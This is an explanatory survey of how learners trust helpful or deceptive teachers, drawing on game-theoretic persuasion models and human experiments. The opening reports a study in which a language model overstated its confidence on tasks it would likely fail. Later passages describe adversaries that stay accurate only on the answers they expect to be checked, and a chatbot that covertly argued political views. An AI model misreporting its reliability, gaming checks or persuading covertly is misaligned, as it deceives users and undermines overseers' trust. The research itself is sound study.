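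Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its reports affect its income. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation for honesty. The user sees how the agent performs only if she gives it the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and losing the job. This helps the agent only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

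### Checks, second opinions and smaller stakes

The most direct way to learn about a teacher is to ask it something the learner already knows or will soon find out. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) designed a task that shows how much this can reveal. On an imaginary planet, the blue and green policies are equally likely to be the better one. A news station presents five experts, who each endorse one policy. Each expert is right with probability 0.75 at a helpful station and 0.25 at an "opposite" station.

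If four of the five experts endorse blue and blue turns out to be better, the evidence favours the helpful station over the opposite one by $3^4/3$, or 27 to 1. If the learner's own feedback is right 80% of the time, feedback that blue is better favours the helpful station by only about 3.5 to 1.

Because there are only two policies, a learner that has identified an opposite station can reverse its reports and learn as much from it as from a helpful one. But when an object has four possible names, a learner that knows the teacher always lies can rule out only the name the teacher gives.

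An adversary that can tell which answers the learner will verify can be accurate on those and lie on the rest. The learner should therefore make its checks unpredictable, like the customer who picks car parts at random. It should also check some answers that matter, because good behaviour at low stakes may be weak evidence of benevolence, as the two-round game shows.

Comparing teachers helps a learner who knows none of the answers. If three teachers who know nothing each guess one of four names, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 16, so agreement suggests that they know the right name. This holds only without collusion, as Shafto and colleagues note, because teachers who have agreed on a false answer will all give it.

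A learner can also limit what a teacher can gain by betraying its trust. In the two-round game, reducing the second stake from 20 to 1 makes the adversary far more likely to reveal itself in the first round. If the learner can divide a decision worth 20 into 20 decisions worth 1 each, and checks the result after each, it loses at most 1 to the first lie and then knows to stop listening. This protection is weaker when the learner can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, or when the adversary can return under another name.

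Some rating systems also score a source on its reports. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models trust as a public score that the sender raises or lowers through its reports, and studies how the sender should manage that score. The buyers in the model do not reason strategically about the sender. Buyers who rely on such a score are vulnerable to the patient adversary, because good reports raise the score whatever the sender's motive for making them.

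### When the data cannot reveal the motive

Data $d$ tell the learner nothing about the motive if a helper and an adversary are equally likely to produce them, once the learner has averaged over everything it doesn't know about the world:

$$\sum_h P_T(d\mid h,\text{helper})\,P(h)=\sum_h P_T(d\mid h,\text{adversary})\,P(h).$$

If this holds for every possible set of data, the learner's belief about the motive stays where it began, however many examples it sees.

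The news stations satisfy this condition when there is no feedback. A helpful station leans towards the better policy, and an opposite station leans towards the worse one. Blue and green are each better half the time, so both stations produce exactly the same mixture of reports, and a learner could not tell which station it was watching, however long it watched. The learner could recognise a station whose experts endorse at random, because all five would agree only 6% of the time, compared with 24% at the other two stations.

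The learner's initial trust then determines what it believes about the world. If it starts 90% sure that the station is helpful rather than opposite, four endorsements for blue make it 87% sure that blue is better. If it starts out thinking the two are equally likely, it learns nothing about the policies either. Schulz and colleagues stress that learning about a source requires some feedback or outside knowledge. Here, the learner could learn about the station if it knew that blue is better 70% of the time, because a helpful station would favour blue more often than an opposite one.

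Feedback cannot show a learner whether an ignorant teacher means well if the teacher's errors have no pattern. In the simplified word-learning model, an ignorant helper and an ignorant deceiver both give each of the four names a quarter of the time, whatever the correct name is, so the child can discover only that the teacher is unreliable. In practice, errors often have a pattern. Someone who doesn't know what a lion is might honestly call it a tiger but is unlikely to call it a clock. Eaves and Shafto added this to the model by making ignorant teachers more likely to guess related words, so that an unrelated word is evidence of ill will. In the experiment they modelled, six- and seven-year-olds preferred speakers whose errors were close to the truth, while four- and five-year-olds showed no preference.

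A learner also cannot identify a teacher with its own agenda while the truth suits that agenda. When the boat is long, a teacher who wants the learner to believe it is long hides each tile exactly as often as an equally determined helper. The learner can tell them apart only when the boat is a different one. Likewise, if an adversary acts exactly as a helper would until one decisive occasion, the learner cannot distinguish the two before then, even by checking every answer.

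## Experiments with people as teachers, deceivers and learners

The Bayesian models assume that teachers and learners reason about each other's choices and act accordingly. Psychologists have tested this with small games in which one party chooses the evidence and the other draws a conclusion from it. People are good at choosing evidence, whether to help or to mislead, but much worse at recognizing when someone is misleading them.

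### What people choose to show

For the boat game, Warner and colleagues seated 64 students in pairs, with each pair at two computers separated by a partition. One student was the teacher, and the other, the learner, bet up to five points on whether the hidden tile was ship or water. Teachers who were helping shared a score with their learner, while teachers who were misleading scored only when the learner was wrong. Each pair played 48 rounds, and the learner knew from the start whether the teacher was helping or misleading.

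When the boat was long, helpers revealed both ends 98% of the time, and misleaders hid one end 99% of the time. Across all six boats, the model's predictions correlated with the teachers' choices at 0.93 for helpers and 0.98 for misleaders.

The model therefore predicts the pattern of people's choices, but a correlation is a poor measure of how strong their preferences are. With a naive learner and the $\alpha$ values Warner and colleagues used, 1 for helpers and −1 for misleaders, the model's helper reveals both ends only half the time and its misleader hides an end four times in five. To match the students, $\alpha$ would have to be about 6.6 for helpers and −5.6 for misleaders. The best choice is easy to see with only three tiles, so people may be less decisive in harder games.

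No display available to the teacher conclusively identifies a medium boat, but helpers found another way to communicate it. In the first three games, 3 of 15 helpers hid the same tile each time, but in the last three games 12 did. Learners' accuracy on medium boats rose over the same period. The pairs had apparently developed a convention in which hiding a particular tile meant "medium boat". Misleaders had no reason to be predictable, and only 1 of 14 was consistent at the end.

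The boat game fixes how much a teacher reveals, since it always shows two tiles. Ransom and colleagues gave the teacher more choice. Their participants played pirates protecting a treasure from an explorer. Both sides see four maps, each with a different region shaded, and only the pirate knows which map is genuine. The pirate has to send a hint made up of a few spots where treasure really lies, and picks one of three:

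- a helpful hint, which rules out every map except the genuine one
- an uninformative hint, which fits all four maps and suggests none of them
- a misleading hint, which resembles one of the false maps

The misleading hint can help the explorer, because true spots that suggest the wrong map may also rule out other wrong maps. This hint excluded none of the four maps in some rounds and one or two in others. An explorer who infers nothing from the pirate's choice of hint has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the genuine map after an uninformative hint. The chance rises to 1 in 3 if the hint excludes one map and to 1 in 2 if it excludes two.

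The 120 students in the first experiment chose the misleading hint less often when it excluded more maps, and sent the uninformative hint more often. The uninformative hint was also the most popular choice overall.

Ransom and colleagues also tested whether the explorer's suspicion affects the hints people choose, since a misleading hint works only on someone who trusts it. They told each pirate that the hint would come from a random member of a crew of six, and that the explorer knew how many of the six were deceivers. The number of deceivers, which ranged from one to five, made no significant difference to the hints people chose, even though an explorer who faces five deceivers in six has good reason to distrust any hint.

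Ransom and colleagues suspected that working out the explorer's state of mind from the make-up of a crew took too much effort, so in a second experiment they told participants whether the explorer believed the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. This time, suspicion had a large effect. People chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a teammate, and the uninformative one more often when the explorer expected an opponent. The researchers recruited 98 people online and excluded 22 who seemed not to have understood the task, but including those 22 did not change which results were significant.

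People adjust a deception to the learner's level of trust when they know it, but they don't reliably work it out for themselves. Neither experiment had a real explorer, and the participants chose from ready-made hints, so these results don't show how well people can invent a misleading hint or whether it would fool anyone.

The averages may also combine two kinds of people. In *What lies behind the data*, Ransom (2019) reports a follow-up with people in both roles. One group took account of the situation and the content of the message. Its teachers were more likely to mislead, and its learners were easier to mislead. A second group was equally cautious in every situation.

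### When teachers may lie

Neither of these games allows false statements. To see what people choose when they can also lie, Ransom and colleagues gave 96 students seven scenarios with a clear motive for deception. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students could choose from the full truth, two lies, two misleading truths (such as "I won $2000 playing Poker") and two irrelevant remarks.

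| Answer | Share of choices | Share if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth | 37% | 14% |
| Misleading truth | 37% | 29% |
| Irrelevant remark | 15% | 29% |
| Lie | 10% | 29% |

In these scenarios, the students preferred misleading answers to uninformative ones, the opposite of the result in the map game. Ransom and colleagues point out that ruling out even one map in four reveals a lot. An irrelevant answer to a direct question is also more conspicuous than a vague hint in a game where every pirate must send one. Because the scenarios were imaginary, the students may also have been more honest than they would be at home.

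Lies were more common when people played against each other for points. In *To catch a liar*, Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) had pairs of students search for stolen money that a gang had buried in rectangular plots. On each of five turns per plot, the learner could dig at a point or ask the teacher for a hint. When asked, the teacher, who could see the plot, marked a point as inside or outside it, truthfully or not. Each pair searched 20 plots, and the learner didn't know whether the teacher was a helper or a deceiver.

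Deceivers lied in 41% of their hints. Another 31% were true but nearly useless, because they marked a point far outside the plot as empty. Helpers gave false hints 6.7% of the time, presumably by mistake, though Montague and colleagues had already removed some pairs in which the helper's hints were mostly false. Many of the helpers' hints marked the corners of the plot from the inside. Such hints made up 85% of those given to the five learners who did best with a helper.

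A model with a negative $\alpha$ would predict far more lying than this if the rules allowed it, but it includes no penalty for getting caught. In this game the learner could check a hint by digging at the same spot, so a teacher who always lied would soon have lost all influence. For the four learners who did worst against a deceiver, about half of the hints were lies, and some of the true ones were useful, marking corners or edges. Four people are too few to show that mixing lies with true hints is the best strategy, but the result fits the theory of credibility, in which an adversary earns trust before using it.

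The Bayesian model describes teachers rather well. It predicts which true examples helpers and misleaders prefer, and that misleaders say less when a misleading hint would reveal too much. But it must be extended to account for the penalty for being caught in a lie, and it assumes teachers have more insight into the learner's suspicion than the crew experiment found.

### What learners do with a known motive

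Learners in the first boat experiment were right 87% of the time with a helper and 51% with a misleader. Most of this gap could come from the evidence alone. A learner could ignore the teacher's motive, answer correctly whenever the display is conclusive, and otherwise toss a coin. With a fully determined helper, this learner would see conclusive displays for the four long and small boats. It would get those four right and, on average, half the medium ones, for 83% overall. It would never see a conclusive display from a fully determined misleader, so it would be right half the time.

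A learner that takes the teacher's motive into account can do better with either teacher. The helper would have identified any boat that wasn't medium, so an inconclusive display from the helper must mean a medium boat, and the learner is always right. Every inconclusive display fits one medium boat and one boat of another size, so a learner facing the misleader can defend itself by always choosing the boat that isn't medium. It is then right about four of the six boats, or 67% of the time, and no choice of true tiles can lower that rate.

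| Teacher | Learner that ignores the motive | Learner that uses it fully | Students who knew the motive | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 83% | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| Misleader | 50% | 67% | 51% | 46% |

The comparison is only approximate because the first two columns assume that teachers are perfectly determined and learners make no slips. But the students who knew they faced a misleader did hardly better than a coin toss. The misleaders had hindered these students but had not steered them towards wrong answers.

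The learners took the teacher's motive into account to some extent. The two groups bet differently on the same ambiguous displays, in the direction the model predicts. When a display showed two adjacent ship tiles and hid the third tile, learners with a helper leaned more towards water than learners with a misleader did. This difference is better evidence for the model than the correlations between its predictions and the learners' bets, which were 0.98 with helpers and 0.93 with misleaders. Half of the twelve possible displays are conclusive, and any sensible learner answers those as the model does. A learner who split their bets evenly on the other six would correlate with the model's first-round predictions at 0.98 or more without considering the teacher.

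Alister and colleagues tested learners on a larger scale in 2023, with 798 people in one online experiment and 804 in another. The participants had to find a rectangle on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, guessing again after each of four clues. A clue marked a point as inside or outside the rectangle and was always true. A computer chose the clues, but half the participants read a story about the person supplying them, a student called Ellie:

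- The helpful Ellie earned more the closer the guess was to the true rectangle.
- The random Ellie only labelled points that a computer had picked.
- The misleading Ellie earned more the worse the guess was, and thought the learner trusted her.
- The uninformative Ellie also profited from bad guesses, but knew that the learner was aware of her aim.

Each participant saw eight rectangles, one per round. In two of the rounds everyone got the same clues, so any difference between the groups' guesses had to come from their beliefs about the teacher.

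The model's learner draws a tight rectangle if the teacher is helpful and one of the largest rectangles that fit if the teacher is misleading. If the teacher is uninformative, it guesses both large and small rectangles, with more weight on the large ones.

Participants with a helpful teacher followed the model closely, especially in the second experiment, but the others did not. In the first experiment, every group drew fairly small rectangles, as if all the teachers were helpful. In the second, participants saw the correct rectangle after every other round, though never after the rounds used for the comparison. This feedback led people with the other three teachers to draw larger rectangles, but they treated the two ill-meaning teachers much like the random one. The value of $\alpha$ that best described their guesses was around zero, meaning they had stopped trusting the clues but had not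 learned to infer the opposite of what they suggested.

Participants can't have done this because they forgot or overlooked the story. They had passed a quiz on it, and at the end more than 80% of those with an ill-meaning teacher said the teacher had been unhelpful. Alister and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first experiment with only the people who had named the motive correctly, and found the same pattern. Many participants in the second experiment wrote that they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

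Part of the shortfall may come from the model, which treats every rectangle as equally likely before the first clue, whereas people may expect a medium-sized one and be reluctant to fill most of the grid. Alister and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably led them to expect larger differences between the groups than they should have. It would not explain why people who knew they had a misleading teacher guessed so much like people with a random one.

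### Working out the motive from the evidence

Warner and colleagues ran the boat game again with 46 new pairs, without telling the learners what their teachers wanted. Learners were right 80% of the time with helpers and 46% with misleaders. Only learners with helpers improved as the game went on. Afterwards, learners rated helpers 3.9 on average and misleaders −2.5, on a scale from −10 ("extremely deceptive") to 10 ("extremely helpful").

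These figures come from only 31 pairs. Warner and colleagues excluded 15 for misunderstanding the instructions, compared with three in the first experiment. In most of the excluded pairs, the learner had failed the test by making more than two mistakes on displays whose answer was certain. But a learner who doesn't know the teacher's motive may suspect that the tiles themselves are false, and would then make such mistakes. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the most suspicious learners along with the confused ones, which would make the remaining learners look more like the model.

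In the search for buried money, teachers could lie, and learners could easily check their hints. Yet learners checked only about 29% of hints from deceivers and 28% of hints from helpers, and 19 of the 52 learners never checked any. Each check used one of the five turns on a plot, but with 20 plots to search, learners could have given up just a few early turns to find out whether the teacher was a helper or a deceiver.

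Montague and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learners were very good at recognising deceivers. On a scale from 1 to 21, learners gave helpers an average rating of 16.6 and deceivers 9.5. The difference is clear, but learners knew that 11 meant no opinion, so their average rating of deceivers, who lied in two hints out of five, was only slightly worse than neutral. The ratings followed the balance between truths the learner had confirmed and lies the learner had caught, so a deceiver could offset an exposed lie with true hints that the learner confirmed.

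The teachers in the rectangle game never lied, so participants could not identify a teacher's motive by catching a lie. The next table gives the percentage of participants who identified the motive at the end. They chose between "helpful", "random", "misleading" and "uninformative", and Alister and colleagues accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" for the two ill-meaning teachers.

| What participants were given | Helpful teacher | Random teacher | Misleading teacher | Uninformative teacher |
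|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, no answers shown | 82% | 64% | 83% | 89% |
| Story, some answers shown | 94% | 51% | 81% | 82% |
| No story, no answers shown | 46% | 30% | 5% | 47% |
| No story, some answers shown | 76% | 30% | 3% | 47% |

Without a story, only 3% to 5% of participants saw that the misleading teacher was unhelpful. Picking one of the four answers at random would have been right half the time, so the clues had convinced nearly all participants that the teacher was helpful or that the points were random, rather than just leaving them unsure. The 47% who recognised the uninformative teacher was no higher than chance, and the 30% for the random teacher was only slightly higher than chance. Participants recognised only the helpful teacher from the clues clearly more often than guessing would allow.

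Seeing the correct rectangle four times did not help people identify the misleading teacher, but it led them to draw larger rectangles. They had noticed that tight guesses turned out wrong and adjusted their guesses, without concluding that someone wanted them to be wrong. Adjusting this way may be enough for a learner who gets regular feedback, but it offers little protection if the feedback stops or the teacher changes tactics.

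*When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), the journal version of this work, describes the pattern as a "helpful bias", in which people assume that a teacher means to help unless feedback shows otherwise, and even then adjust too little. In the first experiment, the bias is hard to separate from a simpler habit, because a small rectangle around the points is also the most obvious thing to draw, and people may draw it without assuming anything about the teacher. People's answers about the teacher's motive are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what anyone drew.

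*Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2024) found that learners still struggled with unhelpful teachers' strategies after practising as deceptive teachers themselves. The 2023 paper had suggested testing whether such practice helps, and there was reason to expect it would, since people who play the misleader choose their evidence much as the model predicts. More surprisingly, the 2026 paper found that people also tended to treat randomly chosen clues as helpful, especially if they had been teachers. Perhaps people who have just chosen every clue for a reason find it harder to believe that someone else chose clues without one.

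The Bayesian model therefore describes learners well when the teacher helps and poorly when the teacher misleads. This may be partly because a helper is easier to interpret. There are only a few good ways to mark a rectangle but many bad ones, and a learner facing a misleader has to guess which of the bad ones the teacher would choose while also looking for the rectangle. Yet a simple rule would have been enough in each game, either drawing a large rectangle or betting against the medium boat. People who knew that the teacher wanted them to fail still did not find these rules, so knowing a teacher's motive is less useful to real learners than the theory implies.

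Outside the laboratory, a teacher with a hidden aim also needs opportunities to act on it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the covert group, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation. The covert group received far less persuasion, so this difference doesn't show that a hidden motive is harmless or that hiding it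 weakens persuasion. Four in ten of them never encountered the topic, and when it came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The motive was also not completely hidden, since the covert group rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. The open conversation is better evidence about the value of knowing a motive, because it changed people's minds even though they rated that chatbot as far more intent on persuading them than one that chatted about autumn.

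## Who controls the final belief

Even a perfectly rational learner that knows what its teacher wants may serve the teacher's aims. The extent depends on what the learner knows, which statements the rules permit, and whether the teacher can commit in advance.

A teacher has the most power over a naive learner whose algorithm it knows, because it can lead that learner to any belief in the reachable set.

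### The prosecutor and the judge

A learner that knows how the teacher selects its evidence is harder to manipulate, but the teacher can still gain a lot. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge only wants to reach correct verdicts, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

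If a naive judge convicts whenever she sees something incriminating, and the prosecutor can always find something, she convicts everyone. Only 30% of her verdicts are correct, because only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and that he chose it to get convictions. The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before he knows what it will find, for example by deciding which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

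His best investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The table compares it with two alternatives for 100 defendants.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

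The result is "guilty" for 60 of the 100 defendants, and 30 of those 60 are guilty. When the judge sees this result, her belief in guilt is exactly 1/2, which is just enough to convict. (If she preferred to acquit in a tie, the prosecutor could make the evidence slightly stronger.) When the result is "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent. She reasons correctly throughout, yet she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

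Bayes' rule imposes one limit on the prosecutor. If an investigation leaves the judge with belief $\mu$ in guilt with probability $\tau(\mu)$, then

$$\sum_\mu \tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is her belief beforehand. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit: for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor can therefore make the judge believe something false about a particular defendant, but he can't make her more suspicious of defendants on average.

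The judge's probabilities of guilt for the 100 defendants must add up to 30. She convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so the prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions. If she acquits a defendant while still thinking guilt is 20% likely, that 0.2 counts toward the total of 30 without helping to convict anyone. The best investigation for the prosecutor therefore leaves her certain that every defendant she acquits is innocent.

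### What the adversary cannot take away

The judge's accuracy is 70% with the prosecutor's evidence, the same as with no evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. A benevolent investigator would have raised her accuracy to 100%.

No investigation that the judge understands can make her less accurate than she would be without it. She can always ignore the result and acquit everyone, which is right 70% of the time, so she follows the evidence only when doing so is at least as accurate. This guarantee covers only her overall accuracy, not which defendants she misjudges. With the prosecutor's evidence, she still makes 30 errors per 100 defendants, but she convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

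Many judges would consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Suppose this judge thinks it is nine times as bad, and so convicts only if she is at least 90% sure. With the same 30% prior probability of guilt, the prosecutor can now win at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases. At that maximum, about 3.3 of every 100 defendants are wrongly convicted. Nine times 3.3 is about 30, so these convictions do as much harm as acquitting all 30 guilty defendants, and the judge is again no better or worse off than without evidence. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can benefit even from an extremely loss-averse judge, provided that he doesn't underestimate her aversion. An investigation designed for a judge who convicts at 50% would never persuade this one to convict.

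The prosecutor wants convictions, but a teacher who wants the judge to be wrong does best to provide no evidence. At a belief $\mu$, the judge's chance of a correct verdict is the larger of $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, and spreading her beliefs out cannot lower the average of that chance. A benevolent teacher therefore reveals everything and a purely adversarial one reveals nothing, as follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's general results. This judge is no worse off with a purely adversarial teacher than with no teacher, which leaves her much better off than the naive learners whom true examples misled.

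The teacher's power also depends on what it knows. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The rate of guilt could be as low as 20%, if every past conviction rested on barely sufficient evidence and every acquittal on proof of innocence, or as high as 70%, if every conviction rested on proof of guilt and every acquittal left the judge evenly divided. An investigation designed for a rate of 30% wins no convictions if the true rate is 20%, because the result "guilty" then leaves the judge only 37% sure, which is too unsure to convict. Designing for 20% is safer, but it gets only 47.5% of defendants convicted if the true rate is 30%.

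The judge is protected only if she correctly understands all her evidence, including what she hears from others. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, shows how even a true and well-meant lesson can harm a learner who misunderstands evidence. Suppose an investor wants to know the returns on two assets, both of which are really 4%. One report gives the return on asset 1, and another gives the average of the two. The investor wrongly thinks that reported returns on asset 1 are twice what they can actually earn, perhaps because of imagined fees, and so concludes that asset 1 returns 2%. The second report still leads them to the correct 4% for asset 2, because they make the same adjustment for asset 1 when interpreting the average.

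Now an adviser truthfully tells the investor that the two returns add up to 8%, and the investor understands this correctly. The investor's existing estimates add up to only 6%, and no pair of returns fits all three reports as the investor reads them. The best compromise, by least squares, is 1.9% for asset 1 and 5.7% for asset 2. The investor's estimate of the sum has improved, but both individual estimates are now worse. Kornemann proves that when a learner has several unknowns to estimate, any additional source can do harm under some misreading of the others. To design a safe source, the teacher therefore needs to know how the learner interprets its other sources, not just how those sources really work.

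### When the teacher can say anything

The prosecutor wins convictions in 60% of cases only because the law makes him report whatever he finds. If he could announce any verdict he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. She would still be right 70% of the time.

A teacher's claims can inform a learner even without proof when their interests overlap. Economists call such communication cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a teacher can convey when it knows a number that the learner doesn't, has a somewhat different aim from the learner, and can neither prove anything nor commit in advance to what it will say.

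Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner wants its final estimate to be as close to the threshold as possible, while the teacher wants the estimate to be 0.1 above it. Exact reports don't work, because if the learner believed them, the teacher would add 0.1 to each one. The learner would then subtract 0.1, so the teacher would add 0.2, and so on.

A vague report can leave the teacher with no reason to lie. Suppose the teacher reports only whether the threshold is below or above 0.3, and the learner picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the threshold is 0.25, the teacher would like the learner to pick 0.35. The true report, "below", leads to a pick 0.2 away from that ideal, while the false report, "above", leads to one 0.3 away. The teacher would like to exaggerate a little, but the only available lie exaggerates too much. At a threshold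 of exactly 0.3, both reports lead to picks 0.25 away from the teacher's ideal of 0.4, which is why the boundary is there.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the teacher in effect reports only which interval the number lies in. In the threshold example, if the teacher wants the learner to end $b$ too high, each interval must be longer than the one below it by $4b$, which limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1.

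| Teacher wants the learner too high by | Most intervals possible | Learner's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.25 |

With a single interval, the teacher's report conveys nothing. This is also a possible outcome at every smaller bias, because if the learner ignores all reports, the teacher has no reason to make them informative. Before the teacher learns the number, both sides prefer the outcome with the most intervals, and in that outcome the learner does better as their aims become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

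The teacher gains nothing from its bias, because the learner allows for it and the learner's estimates are right on average. A slightly biased teacher would prefer to commit to reporting the exact truth, if it could. With a bias of 0.1, this commitment would reduce the average squared distance between the learner's choice and the teacher's ideal from 0.041 to 0.010.

### When the teacher can withhold but not lie

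The learner can do much better if the teacher's statements have to be true and the learner can check them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may withhold information but may not lie.

If the buyer took silence to mean an average box of 50, any seller with more than 50 apples would prove it and charge more. The silent boxes would then hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would prove it too. The average silent box would fall to about 12, then 6, and so on, until silence meant an empty box. Vague statements fail in the same way. The buyer would take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Economists call this unravelling.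 The seller reveals the truth even when it would rather hide a bad box.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

A sceptical customer assumes that any part the mechanic doesn't show is broken, which is the opposite of the convention that let a mechanic say nothing when a car had no defects. This protects the customer from a dishonest mechanic, who gains nothing by staying silent about a defect. But a mechanic whose car has no defects now has to show all 100 parts, as many as a classic teacher needs.

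The prosecutor's aim stays the same throughout, so his example shows how much the rules of communication matter. In the last row, he knows whether each defendant is guilty and can either prove what he knows or say nothing.

| What the prosecutor can do | How the judge responds | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a naive judge something incriminating | Believes it | 100% | 30% |
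| Choose an investigation and report it in full | Weighs the result | 60% | 70% |
| Say anything, without proof | Ignores it | 0% | 70% |
| Prove the truth or stay silent | Takes silence as innocence | 30% | 100% |

When the judge is rational, the prosecutor wins twice as many convictions if he must report everything as he does if he may stay silent. The duty to report helps him because he can choose an investigation that never establishes whether the people convicted are guilty. If he already knows whether a defendant is guilty, the judge can infer the answer from his silence.

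Unravelling needs several conditions and weakens quickly without them. One is that proof must be cheap. If proving the count costs as much as ten apples are worth, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent, and buyers pay them for ten. A seller with 20 apples nets the value of ten whether or not they prove the count.

The learner must also know that the teacher has the evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. Such a seller can hide a bad result among the inconclusive ones, because the buyer can no longer treat silence as proof of low quality. In the apple example, suppose a share $p$ of sellers have no way to prove their count. Buyers then pay a silent seller for

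$$100\,\frac{\sqrt p}{1+\sqrt p}$$

apples, and every seller with fewer than that stays silent. If half the sellers lack proof, this comes to 41 apples. Even if only one in ten lacks it, silence is still worth 24.

A teacher may be able to show only part of its evidence. In one version of Milgrom's game, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and withholds the others. Suppose a product has five independent test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the salesman can show only one. He shows the best, which is 80. A buyer who knows that there were five tests should expect the other four to average 40, and so estimate the overall average at 48. The buyer can't make this correction without knowing how many tests there were.

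Learners have to know which way the teacher wants to shift their beliefs, too. A buyer can assume the worst about a seller's silence because sellers want high prices. If an adviser might want the price to be either high or low, there is no single worst case to assume. Learners also have to be sceptical, but most people in the rectangle game were not, even when they knew that their teacher profited from their mistakes.

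Withholding answers in a known pattern can also reveal what the teacher meant to hide. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a fraud filter that accepts transactions with a risk score below a secret threshold. The filter may refuse to classify 30% of queries but must answer the rest truthfully. If the scores are spread evenly and the filter refuses exactly those within 0.15 of the threshold, a refusal at 0.4 shows that the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.55. A random refusal would reveal nothing about the threshold. When each transaction has only one score, a learner that can choose its queries still finds the threshold quickly from the truthful answers, but in some harder problems random refusals force it to ask far more questions.

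### Learners that judge by past results

The judge and the buyer understand their teacher's situation, but many learning programs have no information about the other party and favour whatever has worked so far. When such a program plays the same game many times, its opponent is in effect its teacher, because the program learns from the opponent's moves.

Computer scientists judge these learners by their regret. If the teacher plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$ in round $t$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff, the regret after $T$ rounds is

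$$\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a_t,b)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

A learner's regret is how much more reward it would have received by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero whatever the opponent does.

The benchmark for the teacher is its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round if it publicly commits to one strategy in advance, possibly a random mixture of moves, and the learner responds in its own best interest. The prosecutor's 60% is one such value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions a teacher can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeatedly playing a slightly adjusted version of the committed strategy. The learner will find the best response by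 itself.

Deng and colleagues use a small game to show that a teacher can sometimes get a much higher payoff by changing its behaviour over time. In the version below, each cell lists the teacher's payoff first and the learner's second.

| Teacher's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

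The teacher wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the teacher loses 2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it can average at most 0 per round, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

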